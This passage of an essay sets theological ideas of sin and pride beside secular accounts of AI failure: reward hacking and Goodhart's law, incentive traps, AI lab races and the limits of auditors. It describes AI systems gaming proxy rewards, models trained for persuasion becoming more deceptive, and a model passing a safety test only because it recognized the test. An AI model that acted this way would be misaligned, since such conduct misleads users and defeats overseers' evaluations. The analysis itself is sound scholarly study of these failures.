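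The model also has two remedies. One is to make the robot leave the omitted features as they are, though it is hard to protect many things that nobody has written down. The other is to let the person revise the proxy as the world changes, whereas the main theorem is about a proxy that nobody revises. The town could tell its software to raise clinic spending from 2, look again at 5, and stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision brings steady improvement, up to a point, if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change things faster than people can react. The robot must also leave people free to revise the proxy.

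Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open their paper with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. A preacher would probably tell this as a story about greed. They tell it as a story about an incomplete wish, which would have starved Midas even if he had wanted the gold for the poor.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

When an AI system raises its proxy in a way that leads to poor results on the true goal, researchers call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a way of behaving, or policy, π earns on average, and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

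J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that the proxy favors π although π′ is really better. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the robot earns more reward for cleaning the attic alone (worth 1 to the owner) than for cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2), so the proxy is hackable. Whether an omission is harmless depends on how much the omitted things are worth together.

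Even the safe proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Under the proxy for attic and bedroom, a 10% chance of cleaning the attic scores 0.1 and a certainty of cleaning the kitchen scores 0, though the owner would much prefer the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't remove this restriction. A useful safe proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, but it may be hard to find.

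This standard is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A reward for washing dishes fails it because the robot would earn nothing for solving climate change, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a milder test. If a proxy correlates with the true reward under some ordinary policy, such as typical human driving, they call it reward hacking when optimizing the proxy does worse on the true reward than that policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a method of correcting a proxy and proves that the corrected version is not hackable in this milder sense. So safe proxies are possible, but designers have to work to get them.

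Experimental results are also mixed. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies for nine simulated settings and saw reward hacking in five. Sometimes the true reward rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising, so early success is weak evidence of safety. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) sorts such behavior into six categories, from exploiting bugs in the environment to interfering with the reward mechanism. All six concern how an AI system behaves toward its reward, regardless of why the designer chose that reward.

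Newer models can often state the rule they are breaking, as the model with the trading-ship charter did. Its designers had succeeded in telling it what they wanted, but it still broke the rule.

### The proxy as an idol

In *The Image and the Idol*, published in Church Life Journal, the theologian Jordan Wales gives an Augustinian account of such failures. Wales grants that nobody can act without simplifying. Even human sight leaves things out, such as markings on flowers that bees can see. In his account, a simplified picture becomes an idol when people, out of pride, cling to it in place of reality and deny whatever it leaves out.

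Wales uses "pride" to mean what Augustine called *superbia*, a preference for domination over giving oneself to others. An idolater replaces God with something small enough to control, and so secretly takes the highest place. For example, the Babylonians sacrificed to statues to get rain and victory, and Ebenezer Scrooge could not see anything that money couldn't buy.

People face this temptation at several points in machine learning. Those who collect training data decide which differences count, and may come to think that what they can measure is all they need to measure. Those who use the results may mistake a good score for understanding. Wales mentions a system that flagged every x-ray from one hospital as a fracture because that hospital treated the most trauma cases. Acting on a prediction can even make it seem to come true. When police send extra patrols to a predicted hotspot, the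 offenses those patrols record feed into the next prediction.

The town's budget resembles disordered love, since clinics are a real good and the software gave up a better balance to get more of them. But the figures in the table would be the same whether the mayor loved clinics too much, forgot about the schools, or had no way to measure what schools achieve. Wales's claim that people accept the image because they want mastery is about motives, so it needs evidence beyond the pattern of the failure.

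### A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

One of Wales's examples is a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score from the program. Unlike most outside researchers, the team could see the program's inputs, outputs and objective, as well as the patients' later health.

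The study included 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the risk score entered the care program automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. If the score had reflected illness equally well for both groups, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

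The software predicted medical costs accurately and did not use race. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the cost forecasts showed almost no bias. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate cost forecasts were bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues list likely reasons for the lower costs, including poor transport, demands from work and children, distrust of the health system and prejudice among doctors.

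The researchers then trained three programs of their own on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows what was in each program's highest-risk group, roughly the top 3%.

| What the program predicts | Black share of the group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
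| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A secular reader can explain this with a faulty proxy. Cost depends on access to care as well as illness, which fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause. Cost was already a poor guide to Black patients' needs before anyone built the program, so strictly speaking it did not collapse under pressure. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that cost was a reasonable choice. Costs are easy to find in insurance records, sicker people usually do cost more, and the care program existed partly to save money. They propose predicting something else. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that the paper's purpose was "to point out where the problem lies and how to fix it."

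A Christian reader can see sin in both the gap in access and the choice to rank patients by cost. Prejudice and a long history of mistreatment contributed to the gap, which many theologians would call structural sin. On the choice of cost, Wales quotes Augustine's complaint that "more is often given for a horse than for a servant," because buyers value things by their own needs. Ranking patients by what they cost the payer looks like a modern case of this.

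However, the charge of greed doesn't fit the details very well. The care programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so a greedy insurer who understood this would have predicted avoidable costs instead of total costs. According to the table, predicting avoidable costs would also have raised the Black share of the highest-risk group by half. Total cost was a poor proxy even for a selfish aim, which suggests that habit or ignorance played a large part in the choice. The charge of idolatry fits better, since people can cling to a familiar number without profiting from it. But so far we have evidence only that people used this number, which doesn't show that they clung to it.

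### Would a sinless designer do better?

To separate limited knowledge from corruption, imagine four designers who differ in both.

| | All-knowing | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Sinless** | A good aim, exactly specified | A good aim and an imperfect proxy, so Goodhart's law applies |
| **Corrupt** | A bad aim, exactly specified | A bad aim and an imperfect proxy |

A sinless designer with limited knowledge still has to use a proxy. The recruiter in the test example still picks lucky candidates, and the planning software still deprives the schools of resources if its designer had no way to measure them. Virtue would help with the Hanoi bounty only if the rat catchers were virtuous too. A corrupt designer who knew everything would avoid these problems but could still do harm. If he were a bigot, he could write an objective that excludes exactly the people he wants to exclude, and theorems about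 proxies would not apply to it. Limited knowledge is therefore enough to cause misspecification, but a corrupt designer can do harm even when the objective captures exactly what he wants.

An Augustinian could object that a sinless designer might have known better, since Augustine counted ignorance as part of the fault that people inherit. But even that designer would not know everything. Most Christians would reserve omniscience for God, and in Mark's Gospel even Jesus says that he does not know the day or the hour of the end. Sin may help explain how much designers don't know, but it can't be the only reason they need proxies.

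No designer is sinless, but some systems come close to a case without human sin because they learned from no human examples. Unlike the chatbots in the previous section, they could not have picked up a vice from human writing. Skalse and colleagues collect several such cases. A boat in a racing game spun in circles picking up bonus items and never followed the track. An artificial evolution process meant to produce a circuit that generated its own oscillating signal instead produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A simulated running creature discovered a cartwheel that scored so far above earlier methods that it broke the simulator.

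The people who wrote the scoring rules were presumably sinners like everyone else, so these cases don't fill the sinless row of the table. But it is hard to see what sin explains in them. A humbler engineer would probably have written the same rule for the circuit, since it takes unusual foresight to forbid picking up signals from a nearby computer. A theologian could suspect haste or carelessness. That would be worth checking, but it would explain these cases only if more careful work would have prevented them, and the agents could use these tricks because nobody had thought of them.

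Besides the boat and the circuit, Skalse and colleagues list one human case, in which universities rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their rankings. Vanity is an obvious possible motive there. But the same mathematical pattern occurs with or without vanity, so finding the pattern in an AI system is very little evidence of vice in its makers.

### Finitude, sin and clinging

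Many theologians would accept this result, because much Christian thought does not treat finitude (a created being's limits in knowledge, time and foresight) as a moral fault. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man* (1941), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr held that being finite is part of being a creature. People sin, in his view, when anxiety leads them to reject their limits and claim more knowledge or security than they have. The philosopher James K. A. Smith argued in *The Fall of Interpretation* (2000) that having to interpret the world from a limited standpoint is part of the good creation and did not begin with the fall. Wales also allows for blameless limits when he distinguishes an image from an idol.

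On this view, an engineer who picks a bad proxy may have done nothing wrong, and the moral question arises once the engineer learns that it has failed. This fits Ruth Groenhout's definition of sin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as the deliberate choice of a lesser good over a greater one. Nobody deliberately chooses cheap forecasts over sick patients before knowing that the two conflict, but a company that has seen figures showing the conflict and changes nothing is making that choice. Writers who allow for unintentional sin would place the sin earlier, for instance in a failure to check whether the proxy works.

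The hospital case is a small test, because the maker, Optum, did learn of the failure. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading", arguing that health systems use many kinds of information besides cost to select patients. One would expect that defense from someone clinging to a proxy, but it also makes a factual claim that the study had partly tested. Of the patients who entered the care program, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest among them would have given 26.9%, so whatever else the doctors knew corrected very little of the bias.

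But the manufacturer had also repeated the analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients. It confirmed that Black patients had more chronic illness than white patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active conditions in total. It then worked with the researchers on a new score that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because the company helped to correct its software as well as defending it in public, a theologian who had predicted that it would cling to the software would have been only partly right.

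One case can't settle how often people cling to a bad proxy, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems show why it matters. Their worst result is about a proxy that stays fixed, and their most hopeful one is about a proxy that someone keeps revising. A sinless designer with limited knowledge would also choose bad proxies, but would presumably replace them soon after seeing the damage. If sin makes people slower to replace them, it can make a correctable mistake last even though it didn't cause the mistake. Theologians who reply this way therefore give up most of their claim to explain why objectives fail, but keep a narrower claim about how long people tolerate the failure.

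That narrower claim does better than an account based on ignorance alone, which has trouble explaining why a firm would read the evidence against a proxy and keep using it. It does less well against the incentive account, since a firm that earns money from a proxy has an ordinary reason to keep it. To add a prediction, Wales's account would have to say that people cling to measures that give them a sense of control even when they gain no money by it. Researchers could test this by comparing teams that invented a measure with teams that inherited one, on the same pay, and recording how long each kept it after seeing equally strong evidence against it. If the inventors held on longer, that would count against a purely financial explanation. But psychologists who study self-serving judgment would expect the same result without appealing to idolatry.

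## Bad incentives and bad wills

When a firm keeps a bad proxy because it makes money from it, the money is enough to explain the choice. The incentive account explains AI failure in general the same way. The people who make AI systems and the people who check them mostly do what they are rewarded for, so harm follows wherever the rewards favor it. Raters will read quickly if a firm pays them by the answer, and an auditor will hesitate to fail a company that can dismiss it. None of them has to be a bad person, and better people with the same incentives might do little better.

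### Contracts that leave gaps

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, one person, the principal, wants something done, and the agent who does it has other aims. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward that guides an AI system to an agent's contract. An ideal contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every situation, but nobody can write one. For example, "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

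Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list six reasons for such gaps and find a parallel to each in the design of AI rewards. People can't foresee everything, working out the terms takes effort, and nobody can enforce a term they can't describe or measure. Sometimes people leave a gap on purpose, to renegotiate when they know more or to let a third party such as a court fill it. Only the sixth reason, strategic behavior, involves concealment. A seller who knows of a problem that the contract doesn't cover may keep quiet because raising it would lower the price. A theologian looking for sin would probably start there, though designers who save effort may sometimes be negligent too.

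Gaps between what an employer rewards and what it wants do particular harm when one part of a job is easier to measure than another. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores will teach to the test, and mechanics paid per repair will mislead customers about what needs repair. The economists Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for the measurable part. By the same reasoning, an AI firm that pays a bonus for releasing on time but cannot measure caution might get more caution by reducing the bonus than by lecturing its engineers on ethics.

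Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote down. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, but a human mover whose contract doesn't mention the vase will walk around it. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job or reputation, and she might feel guilty or ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield count that guilt among the penalties, which makes their account partly about character, since a mover who feels no guilt or shame has little reason to avoid the vase when nobody is watching.

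### Moloch

The best-known secular essay on bad incentives takes its title from Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice, whose worship the Bible condemns. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the modern use of the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to the blogger Scott Alexander.

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, imagines a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters none of them earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if all the farmers use one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off the filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra pollution. One after another the farmers switch off their filters, and they all end up poorer than if everyone had kept them on.

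Nobody in this story wants a dirty lake. Alexander says that nobody literally thinks an ancient demon causes such things, and that imagining the system as an agent helps people notice that it isn't one. He uses an idol's name for an outcome that everyone hates and nobody can escape alone, whereas the theologian Jordan Wales used the word "idol" for something that people cling to out of pride.

The trap still depends on what the farmers care about. A farmer who switches off a filter gains $299 and costs the other 999 farmers $999 in total. A farmer who valued a neighbor's dollar at 30 cents would leave the filter on, because 30% of $999 is slightly more than $299. A reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil argues that people can escape such traps if they are 95% selfish instead of 100%. If that means valuing a neighbor's dollar at 5 cents, it would not save this lake, because the farmer would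 weigh about $50 of harm against a $299 gain. An Augustinian could call the farmers' preference for their own gain a disordered love. The incentive account's result depends on that preference, which the account takes for granted.

Competition can also produce misconduct without a person choosing each act. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative, so a large rise may start from a small base. The models had no salary to protect or career to advance, but rewarding them for success was enough to make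 them less honest.

### Two laboratories in a race

Competition between AI companies may work like the lake example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company's cut in safety testing pressures the others to match it, until they all invest less in safety than they would like and none has gained an advantage. An example with invented payoffs shows how much this depends on motives. Laboratories A and B can each be careful or rush. Each cell lists A's payoff, then B's.

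| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two selfish laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to rush or be careful. If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by being careful. A therefore rushes whatever B does, and B does the same because it faces the same choice. Each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful.

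Now suppose each laboratory wants the highest total payoff, and for simplicity that the two payoffs add up to everyone's welfare. The total is 6 if both are careful, 5 if one rushes and 4 if both do. Each laboratory now gets a higher total by being careful, whether its rival is careful (6 rather than 5) or rushes (5 rather than 4), so better motives end the race without any change in the market or the law.

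Finally, suppose that both laboratories still care only about the total, but each believes that the world gains an extra 2 if it wins the race and loses 2 if its rival wins. A laboratory that rushes alone wins. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance, so the extra gain and loss cancel out. A then values the outcomes like this:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 6 | 3 |
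| **A rushes** | 7 | 4 |

Rushing is again the better choice for A, by 7 to 6 if B doesn't rush and by 4 to 3 if B does, and B reasons the same way. Both laboratories mean well, though at most one of them can be right about who should win. Both end up with an outcome they value at 4 when they could have had one they value at 6.

This result depends on how much better a laboratory thinks the world would be if it won rather than its rival. The difference here is 4, and any difference above 2 restores the race. A laboratory without a high opinion of itself would also rush if it thought its own victory would add nothing but its rival's would make the world worse by 4. Governments can reason this way too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

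The laboratories might also have misjudged the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, so even a selfish competitor may do better by holding back. If so, miscalculation would explain the race without any appeal to greed or pride.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simplified race game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often in the 90% group than in the 60% group,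 and that attitudes to risk would help explain who chose it, but the data supported neither prediction.

They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Players who were ahead tended to choose it less often, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Both patterns fit the incentive account. But people who chose Unsafe in the first round, before seeing their opponent act, also tended to choose it later. Players in the same group faced identical rules, so the rules can't explain why only some of them started with Unsafe. The difference may reflect character, or only what they expected of their opponents. It is weak evidence about anyone's willingness to endanger others, because only the player who took the risk suffered the setback.

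### Pride or overconfidence?

The belief that restarts the race is that the world is much better off if we win, and it resembles what theologians call pride. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Merold Westphal's definition of pride as self-assertion that takes a role "not proper to me". On this definition, pride denies God his place as one's superior and the neighbor a place as one's equal. The part about the neighbor fits the example closely, because a laboratory can fail to treat its rival as an equal either by overrating itself or by underrating the rival.

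Psychologists call it "overconfidence" when people trust their own ability or judgment more than the evidence supports. A laboratory that is overconfident about its own virtue would put the same 2 into the same table and rush for the same reason, so the race alone isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. And if one laboratory is much safer than the other, its high opinion of itself may be neither pride nor overconfidence.

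If A's belief that it is more careful than B is an honest mistake, it should weaken when A sees good evidence that B is just as careful. Pride should lead A to look for reasons to dismiss that evidence, because A wants to be the one who saves the world. Pride therefore explains such resistance better than simple error does, but no better than the psychology of self-serving judgment.

Westphal's definition covers one case that a theory of overconfidence misses. Suppose A judges its own safety record correctly and, because of that record, exposes everyone to a serious risk without asking them. A has not overestimated itself, but it has taken a decision that belonged to others. Westphal could call that pride. A secular critic would say A lacked the authority to decide, and would probably object just as strongly.

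### What AI companies say about their incentives

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar point about authority. Wagman (2026) reports that he has described AI companies themselves as "the next tier of risk". He has also said that AI leaders, himself included, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future.

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic calls its strategy in the race "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This is the belief from the race example that it matters who wins, though Anthropic concedes that many good, wise and reasonable people disagree with it. The constitution also describes commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because success pays for research and brings influence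 over policy and industry norms. The company's stated ideals therefore give it a reason to want revenue, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell from its conduct whether it is following those ideals or pursuing revenue for its own sake.

In *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as believing that AI is dangerous and that it is therefore important for Anthropic to build it first and in the right way. The constitution, however, makes a case only for being at the frontier. This difference matters because a lab that only wanted to keep up could stay careful for as long as its rivals did.

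In the constitution, Askell and colleagues also say they think a wiser and better coordinated civilization would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. They name competition, shortages of time and resources, and immature science as features of a "non-ideal environment" that shapes what Anthropic does. They then add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." An incentive analysis could explain how this environment shapes the company's actions, but it gives no reason for the company to take full responsibility for them. Jesse Couenhoven, who worried that talk of captive wills would remove blame, would want to keep that statement.

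Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders, spoke at the Vatican on May 25, 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI. Anthropic published the speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). In it, Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to stay in business, the need to stay at the forefront of research, geopolitical pressure, and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition." He said these influence people no matter how sincere they are.

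Fortune (2026) describes Olah as a self-declared atheist, so evidently one can name pride as a cause of AI failure without any theology. He treats pride as one more pressure on the people inside a company. Augustine would have treated it as a fault in those people that partly explains why money and status have such power over them. Olah's proposed remedy fits his own description, since he asks for critics outside the companies whom the incentives cannot sway, which assumes that such people exist.

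### Structural sin

The Catholic theologian Kristin Heyer offers a way to consider institutions and wills together. In a 2024 address she described three dimensions of structural sin: structure; culture and ideology; and the interplay of responsibility and habit. *Battling AI Bias*, an essay by DeCosse and Raicu on a Jesuit website, applies her idea to AI. One example is facial recognition. By April 2026, police in the United States had wrongly arrested at least 14 people after treating mistaken matches as accurate, and one of them, a grandmother, spent six months in jail.

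In Heyer's scheme, the structure in this case includes the largely unregulated power of those who build and buy the software. The ideology is the belief that a computer is objective. The habit would be an officer's practice of accepting a match without checking it. Heyer grants that people's sins help create such structures, but stresses that the structures then shape how people see and choose.

An economist would ask what the officer gains by accepting the match and what she loses if it is wrong. Heyer's account can include those questions, but it also implies that beliefs and habits matter in their own right, so they might outlast a change in the officer's rewards. Heyer also urges people to spend less effort working out degrees of complicity and more on taking responsibility for change.

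Theologians disagree about how much of the fault lies in individual wills. Ruth Groenhout holds that lawmakers' pride and greed produce corrupt laws. On that view, bad incentives would originate in somebody's sin. Ted Peters reports in Patheos' *AI and Sin* (2025) that Christopher Reilly traces the evil of AI solely to the people who use it, though Reilly also thinks the technology makes evil acts more likely. Some accounts of social sin, by contrast, allow that sometimes no individual is at fault. Those accounts closely resemble Alexander's Moloch and would explain the lake in much the same way.

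### If someone repaired the incentives

In the race example, a change in incentives could distinguish the explanations. Suppose a regulator fines any laboratory 2 for rushing. A selfish laboratory becomes careful, because rushing now earns it less than being careful does: 2 rather than 3 against a careful rival, and 0 rather than 1 against one that rushes. A laboratory that cares only about the total keeps rushing, since the fine just moves money from the laboratory to the public. Good evidence about the rival would have a different effect.

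| Why the laboratory rushes | After a fine of 2 | After good evidence that its rival is equally trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the highest payoff for itself | Becomes careful | Still rushes |
| It means well and overrates itself by mistake | Still rushes | Becomes careful |
| It means well and is too proud to change its mind | Still rushes | Still rushes |

A ban enforced on both laboratories would stop all three kinds, so the government enforcing it would not need to know which kind it was dealing with. Even two proud laboratories should accept the ban, since each prefers both being careful to both rushing.

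The incentive account predicts that repairing the incentives will largely stop misconduct, while a sin-based account predicts that some will continue in other forms because the fault is in the people. Auditing is one of the better places to test these predictions, since reformers can change who pays the auditors and then check their reports.

If some misconduct continued after the incentives were repaired, that would not show that sin was the cause. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts always have gaps, so the incentive account also expects some misconduct to remain wherever it is still rewarded. Anyone who counts pride as an incentive, as Olah does, can always say that one incentive was left unrepaired. For a fair test, researchers would have to name the incentives beforehand, such as pay, market share and legal penalties, and then see where the remaining misconduct occurs.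 If people went on hiding faults when those incentives favoured honesty, the explanation would have to include something about the people themselves, such as sin or the self-serving judgment that psychologists describe. If the misconduct stopped altogether, the prediction from sin would have failed. A theologian could still say that people were now behaving well for the wrong reasons, but no audit of their conduct could check that claim.

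## The claim that corruption is universal

The universality claim in a sin-based account is that moral corruption affects everyone, including those who audit, regulate and correct others. An auditor with no stake in the result has no incentives left to repair, but the claim still applies to her. People who make this claim often treat five separate theses as one, and someone could accept some of them and reject the rest.

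The scope thesis is that sin affects every person. The extent thesis, which Reformed theologians call total depravity, is that sin affects every faculty, including reason. The concealment thesis is that people tend not to see their own sin. The incapacity thesis is that nobody can cure it without help, and the guilt thesis is that each person is answerable for it.

### A conscientious auditor

Suppose a government agency employs an auditor to check whether a laboratory's new model would help someone build a weapon. She earns a fixed salary, owns no shares in any AI company, has no friends at the laboratory and would not take a job there. She is careful and honest. The model passes a test she devised some years ago. Then a junior colleague shows her a few odd answers suggesting that the model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

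If the scope thesis alone is true, the auditor with clean finances is still sinful, but her sin may have nothing to do with her work. She could be spiteful to her neighbors and still be an excellent auditor. The thesis also doesn't specify how corrupt anyone is, so it fits an auditor whose judgment slips once in a career as well as one whose judgment slips every week.

If corruption is universal, it affects the auditor's judgment too. Reinhold Niebuhr held that sin affects reason as much as the appetites, according to Christianity Today's *The Legacy of Niebuhr*. An auditor may therefore give odd answers less weight when they count against her own test than when they count against someone else's, even though she will add up the scores correctly.

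The theologian Schubert Ogden argues in *The Notebooks of Schubert Ogden* that people can sin while keeping the law flawlessly, for instance by boasting that they keep it. Similarly, an auditor might reach the right verdict on every model but mostly enjoy her power over the people waiting for it. A theologian would call that sin, but nobody would find it by checking her reports.

If the concealment thesis is true, her sincerity is only weak evidence that she is unbiased. Suppose she asks herself whether she is protecting her own test and honestly finds no sign of it. If a biased auditor would find nothing 90% of the time and an unbiased one would always find nothing, the likelihood ratio in favor of her being unbiased is 100/90, or about 1.1. That shifts even odds only slightly, but it shifts them in her favor, so a critic who treats her denial as proof of bias is wrong. Her colleague may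 also see a bias that she can't, because the thesis concerns only what people see in themselves.

The incapacity thesis depends on what "unaided" means. A second auditor with a different test could catch the first auditor's error without making her any less attached to her own test. Theologians usually use "cure" to mean the healing of the person, and the aid they have in mind is God's. *The Triumph of Grace* reports that Niebuhr affirmed salvation by grace as the only cure for original sin, and he wrote that grace gets its significance from a "diagnosis of impotence". Someone who agrees with him can still expect second auditors to do a lot of good by limiting the damage from a fault they can't cure.

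The guilt thesis is the hardest of the five to apply to her. She did nothing wrong if she missed the problem because she ran out of time, which is a case of finitude. But if she missed it because she was fond of her own test, she is answerable for that under the guilt thesis, even though she didn't choose the inclination and couldn't see it. Most employers would retrain her without blaming her.

### Inevitable but not necessary

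In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness*, Niebuhr (1944) argued that political thinkers need the doctrine of original sin. He divided people into children of darkness, who recognize no law beyond their own will and interest, and children of light, who believe that self-interest should answer to a higher law. He criticized the children of light for underestimating self-interest, in themselves as well as in their enemies. He wrote that "there is no level of human moral or social achievement" without some corruption by self-love.

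Niebuhr argues that high ideals don't protect people from corruption, because two desires mix in everything they do. People want to fulfill themselves, which they can do only by giving themselves to others, and they want power and prestige, to feel secure. They justify the desire for power by presenting it as the nobler one. The auditor wants to protect the public and also wants the world to use her test, and she can pursue both by defending it. Niebuhr's own example is Adam Smith, who hoped that free trade would benefit all nations and asked people to sacrifice private interests to wider ones. Large corporations later used Smith's ideas to resist political control of their power.

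Niebuhr also complained that reformers who blame bad government, a bad economy or ignorance never ask how essentially good people could have produced such bad institutions. His question applies to the incentive account too, and the race between two well-meaning laboratories in the previous section is a partial answer. Niebuhr could reply that each laboratory's high opinion of itself is what needs explaining, but an honest disagreement about which of them is safer would also start the race.

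Niebuhr traced sin to the anxiety of being finite but free enough to foresee dangers, including death. In *Man the Sinner*, Patterson relates Niebuhr's comparison with a sailor climbing a mast, anxious about both the crow's nest above and the waves below. The anxiety is not itself sinful and could lead to trust in God. Without that trust, people try to make themselves secure, and the usual result is pride. One kind, which is a risk in auditors' work, is intellectual pride, in which a thinker can't imagine being subject to the error he has detected in others.

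The psychologist Carl Rogers objected that pride is the wrong diagnosis. After thirty years of treating patients, he thought people's chief difficulty was that they despised themselves. Patterson suggests that Niebuhr might have called this pride in disguise, a reply that would make the theory very hard to refute. Patterson also concedes that Niebuhr never discussed sloth, the traditional sin closest to indifference. Both gaps matter for oversight, because an auditor who doubts her own judgment, or who can't be bothered to look again, may pass a dangerous model without overrating herself.

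Niebuhr's best-known formula is that sin is inevitable but not necessary. In *Original Sin, Natural Law, and Politics*, the philosopher Morton White (1956) tried to work out what this could mean. On White's reading, Niebuhr calls an act necessary only if physical causes force it, and sin is not necessary because people transcend nature. But people still can't avoid sinning, and Niebuhr blames them for it. White notes that some philosophers have tried to reconcile blame with inevitability, while others think the two can't be reconciled. Niebuhr agreed that they conflict but accepted both, taking the contradiction as a sign of a truth beyond logic.

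Readers who don't want to accept a contradiction can adopt the probabilistic reading from the first section. On that reading, the auditor could have taken her colleague's evidence seriously this time, but over a career she is almost certain to protect her own work at some point. This claim is coherent and fairly plausible, but weaker than Niebuhr's.

### A laboratory and its critics

Niebuhr would probably have objected to casting AI laboratories as children of darkness and their critics as children of light. Sabella, in *The Wisdom of the Serpent and the Harmlessness of the Dove*, points out that Niebuhr undermines his own division as early as the first chapter, where he describes the struggle between the middle classes and the aristocrats as one between more and less pious children of light, with neither side aware of the self-interest in its own ideals. A laboratory that says it builds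 dangerous technology to keep it out of worse hands, and a campaign group that says it speaks for the public, could easily be another such pair.

In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr argues that all people are equally sinners but not equally guilty. By guilt he means the actual harm and injustice that result from sin, for which the sinner is responsible. Powerful people can do more harm, so they usually bear more guilt. On this view, a laboratory can't answer criticism just by saying that its critics are sinners too. In a passage that Ogden quotes, Niebuhr writes that in politics "there are no saints but only sinners fighting each other", but insists that people must still distinguish between degrees of sin because they have choices to make.

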